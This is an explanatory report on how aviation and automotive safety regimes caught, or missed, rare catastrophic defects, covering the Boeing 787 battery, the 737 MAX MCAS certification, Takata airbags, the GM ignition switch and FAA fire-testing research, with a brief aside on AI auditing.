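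The FAA accepts that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible. It relies instead on development assurance, which means checking the process used to build the system. Engineers must write down the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The worse the possible effect of a failure, the more rigorous this work must be. For software, the FAA recognises the industry standard DO-178 as guidance.

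Careful development probably removes many mistakes, but it gives engineers no failure rate to put into the fault tree. Nobody can run a test long enough to show that a particular process produces software with a failure rate of one in a billion. Engineers can sometimes manage without a failure rate. The software that predicts dangerous changes in wind is complicated, but it can fail only by giving the crew a false alert, misleading information or no prediction. The designers can then make sure that the aircraft survives each of these failures, however often they happen.

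### The Boeing 787 battery

In 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries in its new 787. The agency decided that its existing rules did not cover these batteries adequately and wrote nine special conditions. In its assessment, Boeing classed the venting of smoke from a battery as a hazardous failure, and venting with fire as a catastrophic one. It predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, which was the limit for a hazardous failure.

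On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. One of the eight cells in a battery had short-circuited internally and gone into thermal runaway, the same self-heating reaction that causes e-bike fires. The runaway had then spread to the other seven cells. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. The FAA then grounded American 787s. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the worldwide fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours by then.

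If the prediction was right, the number of events to expect in 52,000 hours and the chance of seeing two or more were:

Expected events = 52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052

P(two or more) = 1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135

This is about 1 in 74,000. This figure slightly overstates the case against the prediction, since people do this calculation only for parts that have failed. But even if the 787 had 100 kinds of part with predictions like this one, the chance that at least one would do so badly would be only about 1 in 740.

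Two events are too few to establish the true rate. The best estimate is one event per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate, with a 95 percent range from about one in 7,000 to one in 215,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is more than 40 times the prediction. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigated the second incident, later counted three cell failures in less than 250,000 hours and concluded that the original calculation was "probably inappropriate".

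The prediction came from the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and knew of no failures among them. The statistics may have been sound for those cells. Three months of continuous use would have given about 30 million cell-hours, enough by the 3/n formula to support a rate of one failure per 10 million cell-hours. Each 787 carried 16 cells, so supporting the same hourly rate for the whole aircraft would have taken about four years of continuous use. But the NTSB found no documented analysis of whether conditions in an aircraft were comparable. The industrial cells did not go through changes in altitude, for example.

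Boeing's more serious mistake was to assume that an internal short circuit would make one cell vent smoke and have no further effect. Its fault tree treated overcharging as the only cause of fire. Boeing based this on a single test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a prototype battery. The neighbouring cells got hotter but did not vent.

The test battery was cooler than its maximum operating temperature and was not electrically grounded, although it would be grounded in the aircraft. After the incidents, the NTSB and UL repeated the nail test at the maximum temperature, and the failure spread to every cell. In three tests by Japanese investigators, the failure spread in the two with a grounded battery, one of which was at only 86°F (30°C), but not in the one with an ungrounded battery. So a single failure could set the whole battery on fire, although Boeing's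 assessment had found no single failure with catastrophic effects. Boeing employees acting for the FAA and the FAA's own engineers had reviewed the assessment without catching the mistake.

The draft guidance Boeing said it was following already recommended extra caution where manufacturers could not fully justify important assumptions. The NTSB argued that Boeing should have either tested the assumption more thoroughly or designed the battery installation to survive the failure of every cell. Boeing did the latter after the grounding by modifying the battery, putting it in a steel enclosure and adding a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure is meant to protect the aircraft even if the whole battery fails, so safety depends less on predicting how often that will happen.

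### Aviation's accident record

The prediction about the 787 battery was a bad one, but the industry has a very good safety record. No US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. American airlines flew about 250 million hours in that time. At the rate British regulators assumed in the 1960s, they would have had about 250 severe accidents.

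Any period that starts just after one crash and ends just before another makes flying look somewhat safer than it is. Better training, navigation and air traffic control also account for much of the improvement since the 1960s. The 250 million hours are spread over many types of aircraft, and are less than a tenth of the flight time needed to confirm a single estimated failure rate of one in a billion per hour. The 787 battery failures caused no deaths, so a record of deaths does not reflect them. The record is good evidence that the system of redundancy, maintenance, training and investigation works, but weak evidence that the predicted failure rates are accurate.

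## Why did certification miss the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX?

Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would recognise a particular software malfunction and correct it within about four seconds. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had good evidence that pilots would do this. The malfunction led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, and the worldwide fleet stayed on the ground for 20 months.

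Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process, according to the Department of Transportation inspector general's report *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. That process depended on Boeing to analyse its own design, and important parts of the analysis never reached the FAA staff who needed them.

### What the software did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the plane handled near a stall. FAA rules require smooth handling close to a stall. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings. When these proved unsatisfactory, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The most detailed account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff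 of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

A sensor on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle got too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. But MCAS used only one of the two sensors on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

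Boeing had already built a safer version for a military tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, with limited force. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

The MAX version of MCAS was also limited at first. It worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds too. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much.

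Angle-of-attack sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment sometimes hit them. The House report cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. We can't calculate a failure rate from this count without knowing how many hours the sensors flew, but it shows that a bad sensor was foreseeable.

### The two crashes

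The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

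A new crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft on 29 October 2018. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

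Bad maintenance can at most explain why a sensor failed, not why one failed sensor could bring down an airliner. Some people blamed the airlines, and Lion Air did have a poor safety record. Investigators also rejected photographs that its mechanic had offered as proof of the sensor repair, because they showed a different aircraft.

### Four seconds

Under the FAA's severity classes, a design in which one bad sensor could cause a catastrophe should not have passed. But Boeing put an unwanted MCAS activation in a less severe class. It reasoned that pilots would identify the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency with its own checklist, and respond within four seconds, as FAA guidance presumed. Relying on a single sensor was acceptable only if pilots responded this way.

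Boeing had run a similar test in a simulator in November 2012. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the situation "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this result several times in internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found no studies to support the pilot reaction times presumed in the FAA's guidance. A failed sensor sets off several alarms that a runaway stabiliser does not, and the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all of them at once.

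A rough calculation shows how much Boeing was asking of the pilots. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep the rate of crashes from this cause below one in a billion hours, no more than 1 in 10,000 crews could respond too slowly:

(1 in 100,000) × (1 in 10,000) = 1 in 1,000,000,000

By the 3/n formula used earlier for aircraft failures, demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 crews, all responding in time. Boeing had tested two pilots, and one had been too slow. The FAA never asked for such a demonstration, because its method let Boeing assume that pilots would respond correctly.

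The NTSB found that on the three flights where MCAS malfunctioned, none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The switches did work once someone thought to use them, but Boeing's other decisions made pilots less likely to do so. Because Boeing expected pilots to handle a malfunction without special training, it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, and most MAX pilots did not know the software existed.

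### What reached the FAA

In June 2013, Boeing employees wrote that they worried presenting MCAS as new might mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing 737 function. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concedes that this was technically accurate. But Boeing had a commercial reason to make the change sound small, because it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money.

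Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the House report and The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* show that it knew much less about what could go wrong.

| Evidence at Boeing | Did the FAA see it before certification? |
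|---|---|
| The simulator pilot who took more than ten seconds | No |
| Questions in 2015 and 2016 from an engineer about faulty sensors and repeated activation | No |
| The decision to make MCAS stronger | Its test pilots knew, but the engineer reviewing the safety assessment did not |
| A revised hazard assessment, which classed a reaction slower than ten seconds as catastrophic | No |
| An analysis that called a sensor failure potentially catastrophic but too unlikely to matter | No |

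No rule required Boeing to share the simulator result, and Boeing treated the sensor analysis as an internal document. In that analysis, Boeing accepted a single catastrophic failure because its probability was low. The FAA's rule did not yet expressly forbid this reasoning.

The FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual did not know that Boeing had redesigned the system to be stronger. Boeing's leadership approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016, and Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the removal request at 11:16 the same day. The House investigators could not establish whether the pilot had heard about the redesign by then.

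The FAA's engineers first got a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that an internal review then found an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have understood how the system worked. Managers were still checking the review when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and they never finalised it.

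### Why the FAA lets Boeing approve its own work

The FAA has had the power to delegate certification work since the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, and Boeing employees made some of the certification findings for the 707 in the 1950s. At first the agency appointed individual engineers. Since 2009 it has authorised a unit within Boeing, which selects its own members under FAA rules.

One reason to delegate certification work to people outside the FAA is the agency's workload. Between 2013 and 2017 the FAA issued 4,173 approvals for modifications to existing designs and 10,340 for new parts, according to the Special Committee (2020), a panel of five aviation experts whom the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes. The FAA's certification service had about 1,340 staff, while about 7,500 people outside the agency could act on its behalf. Another reason is that engineers who work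 on new technology every day know it better than officials who left industry years ago. Canada and Europe also delegate, and in 2018 the US Congress told the FAA to make fuller use of delegation.

Delegates are supposed to put the FAA's interests first, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers. In a survey reported in 2015, many told the inspector general that managers put undue pressure on them. Gates describes documented cases in which Boeing managers pushed for a finding of compliance without allowing enough time for a review. The FAA office that oversaw about 1,500 Boeing delegates had 47 staff, roughly one for every 32 delegates.

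The conflict of interest also affected MCAS directly. A delegate approved the 2013 plan to present MCAS as an addition to speed trim. The engineer who asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure was also a delegate. Colleagues wrongly answered that the software would shut down if the sensor was faulty. In June 2016 a group of Boeing experts decided that the problem did not require a redesign, and the engineer's concerns never reached the FAA.

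### A change to a 1967 design

For the MAX, Boeing asked the FAA to amend the type certificate it had first issued for the 737 in 1967, rather than applying for a new one. This is common practice, and the FAA has amended the certificate for the Airbus A320 family more than 40 times. When the FAA approves an amendment, it examines only the changes and whatever they affect.

This saves effort on parts with long safety records, but someone has to decide which changes matter. Boeing gave the FAA a list of 12 significant changes, including the engines, a longer nose-gear strut and a reshaped tailcone. MCAS came under the eleventh item, "system revisions". The inspector general found that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes and so did not focus on MCAS, which Boeing had not singled out.

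The Special Committee asked experts across the industry and government whether a new certificate would have produced a safer aircraft, and reports that they all said no. They may be right about MCAS itself. As a new system, it could be examined under either procedure, and a new application would have used much the same faulty analysis. But most of these experts had a stake in the existing system, and their opinions are not a test of it. In a fresh review of the whole cockpit, reviewers might have asked how pilots would handle MCAS along with alarms designed for earlier 737s. The committee itself recommended more attention to how new features interact with old ones, and to the combined effect of many small changes.

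### Was delegation to blame?

The Democratic staff of the House committee blamed commercial pressure, concealment by Boeing, and an FAA that was too close to the company and delegated too much. They said that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules were clear evidence that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The Special Committee judged the system effective and delegation appropriate, and warned that dismantling the system could make flying less safe. It recommended better analysis of human error, better communication and formal safety management at manufacturers. Leading House Republicans took a similar view in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves & Graves Statement*, saying that the FAA had followed its process but needed to re-evaluate its assumptions.

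The Special Committee bases much of its case on aviation's safety record. It notes that the fatality rate for air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. Both MAX crashes happened in fiscal year 2019, but the figure excludes them because the airlines were foreign. The United States has about a billion air passengers a year, so counting the 346 deaths from those crashes would have raised the rate by about 35 per 100 million. The starting year was also unusually bad because of the ValuJet and TWA 800 disasters. Flying is still very safe, but that record is weak evidence of whether the FAA can judge new flight-control software.

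The committee also described its work as collaborative rather than investigatory, and the Transportation Secretary had told it not to evaluate the technical assumptions behind the MAX. It could therefore establish that people had followed the process, but was poorly placed to judge Boeing's evidence. The House staff obtained internal emails and test results, and their account explains much better how this fault got through certification.

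They are less convincing on how much delegation was to blame. The FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing by late 2013, 79 of 91 by November 2016, and all of them by March 2017. (The Special Committee counts 93 plans and says 35 were delegated initially.) But the FAA kept the two safety assessments most relevant to MCAS until the last few months. It delegated final approval of one in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, just after rejecting a draft because some information needed correcting.

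Even an FAA engineer who kept those files until the end would have been reading documents that left out the stronger MCAS and the simulator pilot's slow response. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the international panel also found that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system. Taking work back from Boeing would have removed a conflict of interest, but without more expert staff and fuller disclosure, the FAA might well have missed the same fault. AI auditing proposals that cite the MAX as a warning against self-certification face the same difficulty, because an outside auditor may know less about a system than its developer.

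### The 2020 reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act keeps delegation but makes it unlawful to interfere with delegates' work or put undue pressure on them, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021). Manufacturers must adopt formal safety management systems and disclose the details of any system that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots. The FAA must review its guidance on cockpit design and human error. The act also repealed two provisions of the 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by delegating as much as it could.

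These measures deal with the problems that investigators found, but some of the work has been slow. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in February 2021. The FAA accepted all of them, but many had target dates almost five years away, and two were still open in June 2026. One of the two is about updating the rule for changed products, whose procedure let Boeing list MCAS under "system revisions".

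The reforms' effect on certification times is harder to determine. The original MAX took five years to certify. Two other versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were waiting for approval in January 2020 and still did not have it at the end of 2025. Tougher scrutiny probably contributed to the delay, but Boeing also had to fix an engine anti-icing system that could overheat.

The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers, though it has taken back some tasks. In 2019 it began issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX itself. This certificate confirms that the finished aircraft matches the approved design. In September 2025 the FAA began to let Boeing issue some of these certificates again.

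### What more testing would have caught

More flying of the same kind would probably not have exposed the fault. Boeing and the FAA both flew the MAX with MCAS working and with it switched off, but the danger arose when MCAS responded to a false high sensor reading. If such readings occurred once in 100,000 hours, a 5,000-hour flight-test programme would have had only about a 5 percent chance of encountering one. Even then, test pilots who knew about MCAS might have coped better than an airline crew who had never heard of it.

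Testing ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, with a failed sensor and every resulting alarm, would have been much more likely to show that Boeing was wrong to assume pilots would respond quickly enough. If half of all crews responded too slowly, testing five crews would have given a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If one crew in ten did, 29 crews would have given a 95 percent chance. Confirming the assumption to the standard for catastrophic failures would have taken tens of thousands of crews. It would have been safer to use both sensors and limit how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, so that less depended on the pilots. The FAA (2022) began its list of safety issues with the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement.

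Nobody ran that simulator test before certification, because the test plan was based on a safety analysis that had already assumed how pilots would respond. Any regulator that relies on a developer's own analysis can miss a danger that the developer ruled out before planning the tests, even if the regulator checks every calculation and witnesses every test. To catch such a mistake, the regulator needs to see results that contradict the analysis, learn when the design changes, and be able to order its own tests.

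It also has to keep the developer from influencing those tests. When the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee investigated the work to return the MAX to service, its staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

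## Were rare catastrophic defects found by routine tests or by investigators?

Routine tests did not find two car defects linked to more than 140 deaths in the United States. Takata's airbag inflators became dangerous only after years of heat and humidity, but crash programmes test new cars. In some General Motors (GM) models, a driver's knee could knock the ignition switch out of position and disable the airbags, and crash tests do not check for that. Takata learned of its first burst inflator in 2003, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, received its first complaints about the GM cars in the same year. Nobody properly explained why the inflators burst or recalled the cars with the faulty switch until about 11 years later.

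Aviation has made better use of its laboratories. After several accidents, a government fire laboratory helped develop new tests that later aircraft must pass, though in aviation, too, people had usually died before the tests changed.

### Why Takata's inflators passed

An airbag inflator is a small steel canister in which a solid propellant burns and fills the bag with gas. In 2000 the Japanese supplier Takata began producing inflators with a propellant based on ammonium nitrate. This propellant made more gas for its weight than older ones, so the inflators could be smaller and lighter, but it was sensitive to moisture.

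NHTSA hired Harold Blomquist, a chemist who had developed a similar propellant for a competitor, to check the explanations for the ruptures. *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D* describes a slow process that begins when humid air seeps past the inflator's seals. For the first few years, a smaller charge of a different propellant, which starts the burn, absorbs most of the moisture. When the car heats up in the sun, this charge releases water, which the main propellant absorbs. Daily heating and cooling then merge small crystals in the damp propellant into larger ones, leaving pores between them.

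In a crash, hot gas enters the pores, and the propellant burns all at once instead of layer by layer. Pressure normally peaks at about 40 megapascals, but in a damaged inflator it can reach 80 to 100. The canister then bursts and throws metal fragments at the driver or passenger. According to a computer model that Blomquist judged sound, the inflators become dangerous after six to nine years in hot, humid places such as Miami, and after 15 to 25 years in places such as Denver.

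A crash test of a new car could not reveal this defect, and the factory's tests did not reveal it either. Every inflator in the group that humidity later damaged had passed a helium leak test. When investigators repeated that test on 50 old inflators, three leaked more than the limit.

Carmakers also required tests that aged the inflators artificially. TK Holdings (2016), Takata's American subsidiary, explained to NHTSA why these tests had missed the defect. Laboratories repeatedly heated and chilled the inflators. As an inflator cooled, the pressure inside it fell and drew in outside air, but cold air holds very little water, so the test dried the propellant out. Over its life, an inflator in a car took in nearly 40 times as much water as one in the carmakers' tests.

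Adding a little water to the inflators would have made the test much better at exposing the defect. When Takata later added 0.6 percent water to some inflators, they ruptured after 200 cycles of heating and cooling. Inflators of the same type without added water ruptured after 2,000 cycles, so a much longer version of the old test might also have exposed the defect. But nobody had a reason to add water until they suspected humidity.

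Takata also misled carmakers. Some inflators failed production tests in 2000, and a few ruptured, but the final reports to carmakers omitted the failures or contained altered results. TK Holdings maintains that these failures had a different cause from the later ruptures in cars. If so, accurate reports would not have revealed the humidity problem, but carmakers who knew about the ruptures in testing might have watched the inflators more closely.

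### Bad batches hid a design flaw

When the first inflator burst in a car, in Switzerland, Takata concluded that the factory had probably packed in too much propellant. Over the next ten years it blamed propellant that got damp after pressing, a weak press, mixed-up production lots, a reject mechanism that operators could switch off, and propellant left out over weekends. These explanations applied to particular batches, so the recalls covered only those.

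Takata was partly right, since Blomquist found that some early inflators were badly made and formed a separate group from the ones that humidity damaged. But having a plausible explanation for the first ruptures made it harder to notice that well-made inflators were failing too.

Some of the warnings came without a crash. In 2010 carmakers recalled some vehicles outside the United States after four inflators ruptured during disposal at Japanese junkyards. Takata thought those inflators were missing parts. In August 2013 an inflator ruptured in a Florida car that no recall covered, so faults in particular batches could no longer explain all the ruptures. More ruptures followed in humid places, and by May 2014 Takata suspected long exposure to humidity.

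The Senate Commerce Committee criticised NHTSA because its inquiry of 2009 and 2010 into Takata's inflators covered only the scope and timing of two recalls, and the agency did not open a full investigation until June 2014.

NHTSA could put pressure on Takata in ways that a test laboratory cannot. In November 2014 it asked Takata to support a nationwide recall of certain driver's airbags, and Takata refused, arguing that the data did not justify one. In February 2015 the agency said it would fine the company $14,000 a day until it fully answered two orders for information. Takata agreed to nationwide recalls that May. In November it accepted a $70 million penalty and admitted that it had not told NHTSA about the defect on time.

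Several laboratories worked out the chemistry behind the inflator ruptures. Takata paid the Fraunhofer institute in Germany, Honda hired the consultancy Exponent, and ten carmakers jointly hired the rocket maker Orbital ATK, which produced an *Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report*. When NHTSA expanded the recall in 2016, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NHTSA and Blomquist had reviewed three independent investigations and confirmed the cause.

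By then, Takata had test-fired more than 220,000 inflators from cars and cut open about 27,000. Testing this many inflators matters when a defect is rare. If one old inflator in 1,000 bursts, crashing 37 old cars with two front airbags each would give NHTSA only a 7 percent chance of seeing at least one burst (1 − 0.999⁷⁴). At the same rate, firing 220,000 inflators would produce about 220 bursts.

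Identifying the cause did not make the cars safe, because a defective airbag could still kill people until someone replaced it. In October 2016 the Bureau of Transportation Statistics reported 11 deaths in the United States and said that only about 40 percent of the 28.8 million airbags then under recall had been repaired. NHTSA now counts 28 deaths, at least 400 alleged injuries and about 67 million recalled airbags. Some of the 17 additional deaths may come from crashes before that report that NHTSA had not yet linked to Takata.

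### What NHTSA already had on the GM switch

If the ignition switch in one of the GM cars slipped from "run" to "accessory", the engine stopped, the steering and brakes lost their power assistance, and the airbags would not deploy. GM had recalled 8.7 million vehicles over the switch by June 2015, and its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general examined NHTSA's part in the case in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). NHTSA's defects office collects complaints from owners. Under a law passed in 2000, carmakers must also send it warning data, including every claim of a death or injury. Between 2003 and the recall in February 2014, the office received 9,266 complaints about the affected vehicles and about 2,000 death and injury reports from GM. These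 covered all kinds of problems, but some described the switch defect precisely.

| Year | Evidence that reached NHTSA | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | A driver reported that the engine shut off three times when a knee hit the keys | Contractors filed the complaint under "unknown or other" and headlight switches |
| 2007 | A police report and NHTSA's own crash investigators linked the switch to airbags that did not deploy | Two employees read the police report but missed the link; the defects office did not review the crash investigators' report |
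| 2007 | A staff proposal to investigate the airbags cited 29 crashes and four deaths | A panel rejected it without recording why |
| 2008 | The employee monitoring the airbag problem left | Nobody took over |
| 2010 | A second crash investigation had found the switch in the "accessory" position | Two employees read the findings, but neither reported them |
| 2012–13 | GM sent 13 reports that may have concerned the switch | Staff reviewed only one, mainly because their software could not read GM's new file format |

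The police report, from Wisconsin, is dated February 2007, seven years before the recall. After a fatal crash, a state trooper noted that the ignition switch appeared to be in the "accessory" position. The trooper searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about Chevrolet Cobalts that had turned off while someone was driving. Three of the complaints mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. The trooper concluded that the switch position was probably why the airbags had not deployed.

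NHTSA's panel thought the airbags had not deployed because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An airbag investigator also found that the Cobalt's complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars. But complaints are a poor guide to fatal defects, because people who die in a crash cannot file them. Only three of the 9,266 complaints mentioned a death, compared with about 90 of GM's 2,000 reports. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 models with possible airbag problems, and the Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints but fourth for deaths.

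The defects office was also very small. One employee did the first reading of about 330 complaints a day and spent half the day on other work, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. About a tenth of complaints went on to eight other screeners. Three people who screened airbag complaints had no training in airbags.

About 70 percent of the investigations that the office opened in 2011 and 2012 ended in a recall. Some screeners told the inspector general that they held back proposals that managers seemed likely to reject, so the high percentage may not be a sign of efficiency. To catch rare defects, the office would have had to open more investigations that ended without a recall.

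NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations, but pointed out that its investigations over the previous decade had led to 1,889 recalls. The GM case is not a fair sample of NHTSA's work, since people tend to remember the defects that investigators missed. The audit did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew. GM employees had described the fault in reports from 2005 and 2007, and GM filed one under engines and the other under electrical problems. NHTSA never opened an investigation of the switch, and GM itself notified the agency of the defect in February 2014.

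### How cabin fires changed the seat test

Rules dating from 1972 required the foam and covers of aircraft seats to pass a Bunsen burner test. FAA's *Flammability Requirements for Aircraft Seat Cushions* (1984) explains that this test was too easy because the intense heat of a large cabin fire can break through the cover and ignite the foam, which then gives off smoke and toxic gas. The FTC's case against the plastics industry had exposed a similar weakness in small-flame tests of building foam. Accident investigations and the FAA's experimental fires both showed that burning cushions played a dominant part in spreading a cabin fire.

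The FAA set up an advisory committee in 1978, with support from about 150 experts. The committee recommended wrapping the seat foam in a thin fire-resistant layer, and researchers at the FAA and NASA developed the idea. The FAA's new test used a kerosene burner adapted from one that industry already used to test metal tubing. The test exposes a sample seat to the flame for two minutes, and the samples may lose no more than 10 percent of their weight on average. The FAA tried more than 300 materials, and over 100 met this limit.

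The rule took effect in November 1984 and gave airlines three years to refit their aircraft. The burner test became routine, and FAA (2019) still listed it as a requirement.

Past deaths also helped to justify the cost. A federal laboratory, the Center for Fire Research at the National Bureau of Standards, used accident records to estimate how many people the new cushions would save. In its middle case, 43 extra seconds to escape would save 13.6 lives and $2.21 million in damage a year. The FAA valued each life at $650,000:

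13.6 × $650,000 + $2,210,000 = $11.05 million

The cheapest option, a fibreglass layer, would cost $9.6 million, so the rule barely paid for itself. At the $500,000 per life the bureau had used, the benefit would have been only $9.0 million. With fewer deaths on record, the FAA would have struggled to justify the rule.

Seats also became stronger. FAA's *Aircraft Survivability* (2022) lists "16g" seats, designed for loads of 16 times the force of gravity, among the changes that help passengers survive accidents. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2003) reports 18 completed regulatory actions on cabin safety and health, including requirements for safer seats and fire-blocking cushions.

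### Three accidents and a warning

Three accidents in the late 1990s killed a total of 569 people and drove much of the FAA's later fire research, according to *Improvements in Aircraft Fire Safety Derived From FAA Research Over the Last Decade* (Sarkos, 2011), a review by an FAA fire researcher.

| Accident | Deaths | What went wrong | Change in the rules | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuJet, May 1996 | 110 | Oxygen generators started a fire in the cargo hold | Ban on carrying them as cargo on passenger aircraft, December 1996 | Under 8 months |
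| TWA 800, July 1996 | 230 | A fuel tank exploded | Requirement to make heated centre fuel tanks less flammable, July 2008 | 12 years |
| Swissair, September 1998 | 229 | An electrical fault started a fire above the ceiling | Tougher flame test for insulation, July 2003 | Almost 5 years |

Banning one kind of cargo needed little new engineering. Making fuel tanks safer took much longer because the FAA first had to develop a practical way to replace some of the oxygen in them with nitrogen and test it in flight.

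A year before the Swissair accident killed 229 people, the FAA's laboratory had evidence that the flame test for insulation was unreliable. A 1997 report found that different laboratories got erratic results, and that the type of film later found on the Swissair aircraft only marginally passed or failed. The plastic film is hard to ignite in open space because it tends to melt and shrink away from a flame, but trapped heat can set it alight in a confined space above a ceiling. The FAA adopted a tougher test only after the accident.

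By 2011, less than two years before the Boeing 787 battery failures, the laboratory had similarly found that overheating in one lithium cell could spread through a cardboard box of loose cells shipped as cargo. An aircraft's battery is different from such a shipment, but the finding was still a warning that overheating could spread from cell to cell.

Between disasters, the laboratory looks for safer materials and for replacements for fire-extinguishing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It also keeps a handbook of test methods and holds meetings open to the industry, according to FAA's *Fire Safety Research*. Some of its work comes before any accident, as when it burned composite fuselage material to help the FAA decide whether the 787's new structure was safe enough. The same researchers have provided forensic analysis for accident investigations.

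Public money pays for this work. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Budget Highlights* (2025) puts the FAA's research account, which is paid from a federal trust fund, at $280 million for 2024. The account covers all kinds of FAA research, so the fire laboratory gets only part of it.

Sarkos cites a study of 1,036 accidents between 1968 and 2007. In survivable accidents, the risk of death halved over the period, and the risk of dying from fire fell by about two thirds. Sarkos credits FAA research with much of the improvement, but the study did not separate the effect of that research from the effects of other changes in aircraft and rescue services.

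### The first victims supply the evidence

After people died in aircraft fires, investigators found out why, the FAA wrote a new standard for seat cushions, and laboratories now routinely test new designs against it. This process protects later passengers, but only after earlier ones have died. The harm was greater with Takata's airbags because the recalls were repeatedly too narrow, as new ruptures showed.

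Routine tests of products as they age can find defects sooner, before anyone is hurt. In early 2016, about 40 million Takata inflators with an added drying agent were not under recall. To check them, Takata recommended that carmakers retrieve 1,000 of each of several types, preferably from the oldest cars in Florida, where heat and humidity would have done the most damage.

Even 1,000 inflators are too few to rule out a rare defect. By the 3/n formula used earlier for aircraft failures, 1,000 firings without a rupture would show only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 rupture. In 40 million inflators, that could still mean 120,000 dangerous ones. Measuring the pressure inside each inflator helps, because abnormal pressure can reveal damage too slight to burst the canister, which gives investigators many more cases to study than ruptures alone.

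### Shared laboratories or separate powers?

In these cases, routine testing may have built up the people, instruments and data that investigators later needed. The best evidence is the FAA's fire laboratory, which had staff who knew how materials burned and could adapt an existing industrial burner. The laboratory also found the problem with the insulation test before the accident.

NHTSA's Vehicle Research and Test Center in Ohio also offers some support. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Research & Testing*, its staff study crashes, help to standardise crash-test dummies and examine suspected defects. NHTSA's older page, *About VRTC*, shows that a single division used to handle both crash tests and defect investigations. People who regularly take cars apart and crash them are well placed to reproduce a suspected fault.

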